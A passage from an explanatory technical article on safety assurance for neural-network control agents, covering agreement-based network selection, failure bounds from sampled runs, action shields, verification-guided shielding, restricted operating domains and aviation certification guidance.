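| Balancing a pole | 16 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Driving out of a valley | 16 | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| Controlling internet traffic | 16 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Adding two numbers | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Choosing the same numbers of networks at random would have had about a 1 in 59,000 chance of avoiding every bad one. The arithmetic result makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers built that pool from the five best and five worst of 50 networks. The method also discarded 15 of the 29 good networks, but that matters little to a developer who needs only one.

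The method depended on the verifier. When Amir and colleagues replaced it with gradient searches, the searches often missed the largest disagreements, and in most cases the method then selected networks that did poorly under the new conditions.

Networks that agree can still be unsafe. A network counted as "good" here if it had a high average reward or a small error, even if it had unsafe inputs. Networks can also agree on a mistake, as the superhuman Go programs did when they misjudged the same large rings of stones. The method should work better for agents like those in Jumping World, whose unsafe inputs differed from one agent to another. Harmless differences can also count against a network. For example, two robots may both safely avoid the same obstacle by turning in opposite directions.

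The computation required grows with the number of pairs. Sixteen networks form 120 pairs, but 780 would form 303,810. The pole-balancing task alone took 48,000 queries, so a developer with hundreds of candidates would have to filter them by property first and compare only those that remain.

### Guarantees from sampled runs

If a network is too large to verify, a developer can still use sampled runs to estimate bounds on its probability of failure. Prashant and Easwaran (2026) did this for a pole-balancing cart and a simulated four-legged robot in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*. They recorded 1,000 runs of each agent, labelled each run safe or unsafe, and used the labels to compute lower and upper bounds on the probability of an unsafe run, with confidence set to 99.9%.

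They also used the runs to decide where to train further. A second network compressed the images of the states into a few numbers. In this compressed space, the researchers fitted a cautious boundary around the states that seemed safe and a more generous one outside it. States between the two boundaries were "tentatively unsafe", and further training concentrated on them:

| Agent | Before further training | After ordinary further training | After targeted training |
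|---|---|---|---|
| Pole-balancing cart | 21% to 48% | 21% to 43% | 10% to 15% |
| Four-legged robot | 11% to 41% | 20% to 45% | 9% to 18% |

Targeted training helped, but an agent that may fail in 15% of runs is still far from safe. Sampling can establish a much lower upper bound for a better agent. At 99.9% confidence, the bound after n runs without a failure is about 7/n, rather than the 3/n given by the rule of three, so 1,000 such runs would put the failure rate below about 0.7%.

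These limits apply only if runs in actual use resemble the sampled ones. That may be true for a robot in a fixed warehouse, but it stops being true if the warehouse changes or an attacker chooses the inputs. For example, a limit from ordinary games of You Shall Not Pass would not have covered games against the blockers that lay on the ground.

### Shields

A shield checks each of the chosen agent's actions before the agent carries it out. If the action would break a rule, the shield replaces it with one that wouldn't. For the original one-sensor robot, the shield only has to stop the robot whenever the reading is at most 0.2. This removes the danger between 0.19 and 0.2 without changing the network.

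Shielding avoids the main difficulty of verification, which is accounting for every input in a region. A shield handles only one input and one action at a time. Its check doesn't depend on how the network computed the action, so the size of the network hardly matters.

Developers often write the rules in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. The rule "always not COLLIDE" forbids a collision at any step. A program can then build a shield from these rules. Older methods required a finite number of possible states, but *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a newer method that also handles continuous sensor readings.

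The shield that prevented all collisions in Particle World also made the five agents 31 to 40 times slower. It replaced between 5.3% and 11.0% of their actions, so about nine times in ten its calculations changed nothing. Many of the replacements were probably unnecessary, because the agents' collision rates without a shield were all below 1%.

Whether such a slowdown matters depends on how fast the agent was before. If the network takes 0.1 milliseconds to choose an action, a 40-fold slowdown brings this to 4 milliseconds, which is fast enough for many robots. If the network takes 10 milliseconds, the robot would have to wait 0.4 seconds for each action.

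A shield also has weaknesses that more computing power won't fix. It needs correct rules and a correct model of what each action does. It can choose a safe action only if one exists, so it can't help an agent that must move while obstacles touch it on all sides. If it relies on the same sensors as the agent, an attacker who falsifies a reading corrupts the input to both. The replacement action may also be safe but poor for the task, and a robot that keeps avoiding a wall may never reach its target.

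### Running the shield only where the agent needs it

*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reduces the slowdown by switching the shield off wherever a verifier has proved the agent safe. The method has five steps:

1. The sampling algorithm ε-ProVe divides the input domain into boxes and marks each one as safe or unsafe.
2. Marabou checks the boxes marked safe. If it finds an unsafe input in one of them, the box counts as unsafe.
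3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe boxes into fewer, larger ones. Particle World agents had about 60,000 unsafe boxes on average, and searching through all of them at every step would take too long. The merged boxes also contain some safe inputs, which costs time but doesn't reduce safety.
4. A solver turns the list of boxes into a logical formula and simplifies it.
5. While the agent runs, a program checks whether the current input is in an unsafe box and calls the shield only if it is.

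For each Particle World agent, the formal check in step 2 took 1.4 to 2.3 hours on a 160-processor cluster. The rest of the preparation took at most 13 minutes. The researchers left step 4 out of the final comparison because the formula was slightly slower to use than the list of boxes.

The guided shield ran in 29% to 45% of steps in Particle World, and the agents were 13 to 22 times slower than without a shield. In the navigation task, a full shield made the agents 4.4 to 4.8 times slower, and the guided shield made them 1.5 to 3.6 times slower. Part of the remaining slowdown comes from looking up the boxes. For one Particle World agent, a full shield made each step 40 times as long. Using it in 28.6% of steps should slow the agent by a factor of about 12, but the measured factor was 14.1. The lookup probably explains much of the difference, although the length of the runs also affects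 the comparison.

In navigation, the researchers skipped step 2 to save time, so the low slowdown comes with only a probabilistic guarantee. If a box that ε-ProVe marked safe contains a few unsafe inputs, the shield stays off when the robot meets one. A full shield would check every action.

The results also suggest another way to choose among agents. Three of the five navigation agents needed the shield in 1.3% to 3.4% of steps and were at most 1.8 times slower. The other two needed it in 53% and 62% of steps and were about 3.5 times slower. If a shield makes all the candidates acceptably safe, the developer can choose the one that needs it least. But the map of unsafe boxes applies to only one set of weights, so the developer has to make a new map after any further training.

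### Restricting the conditions of use

An operator can also keep the agent out of situations where it is unsafe, instead of correcting its actions. For example, the robot with two sensors learned to drive forward when its front reading d exceeds 0.14 + 0.08s, where s is its side reading. When s is below 0.75, this threshold is below 0.2, so the robot wrongly moves at some readings of d up to 0.2. If the robot operates only where s is at least 0.75, the threshold is at least 0.2, and the same network is safe on every permitted input.

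The restriction leaves only a quarter of the original domain and keeps the robot out of narrow corridors. The operator also has to enforce the limit, which could be done with a separate monitor that reads the side sensor and stops the robot when s falls below 0.75. This is simpler than a shield, since the monitor needs only one fallback that is safe in every situation. Stopping is usually an available fallback for a robot on the ground, but not for an aircraft in flight.

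Barrier functions can make some restrictions easier to enforce. If the model of the braking robot's motion is correct, the operator only has to check at the start that the robot's distance d is at least twice its speed v.

Aviation guidance uses restricted conditions in a similar way. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define an "operational design domain", the range of conditions in which the system should work. Developers have to show that their data represent this domain and monitor whether the system stays within it. EASA also asks for evidence that the trained network is stable and robust, which may come from formal methods, though they are not a general requirement. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and certifying aviation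 products that use machine learning. For a network like those of ACAS Xu, with five measurable inputs, a developer could write the domain as a box and give it to a verifier. For a camera-based landing system, conditions such as "daylight" and "light rain" do not mathematically describe the images the network may receive.
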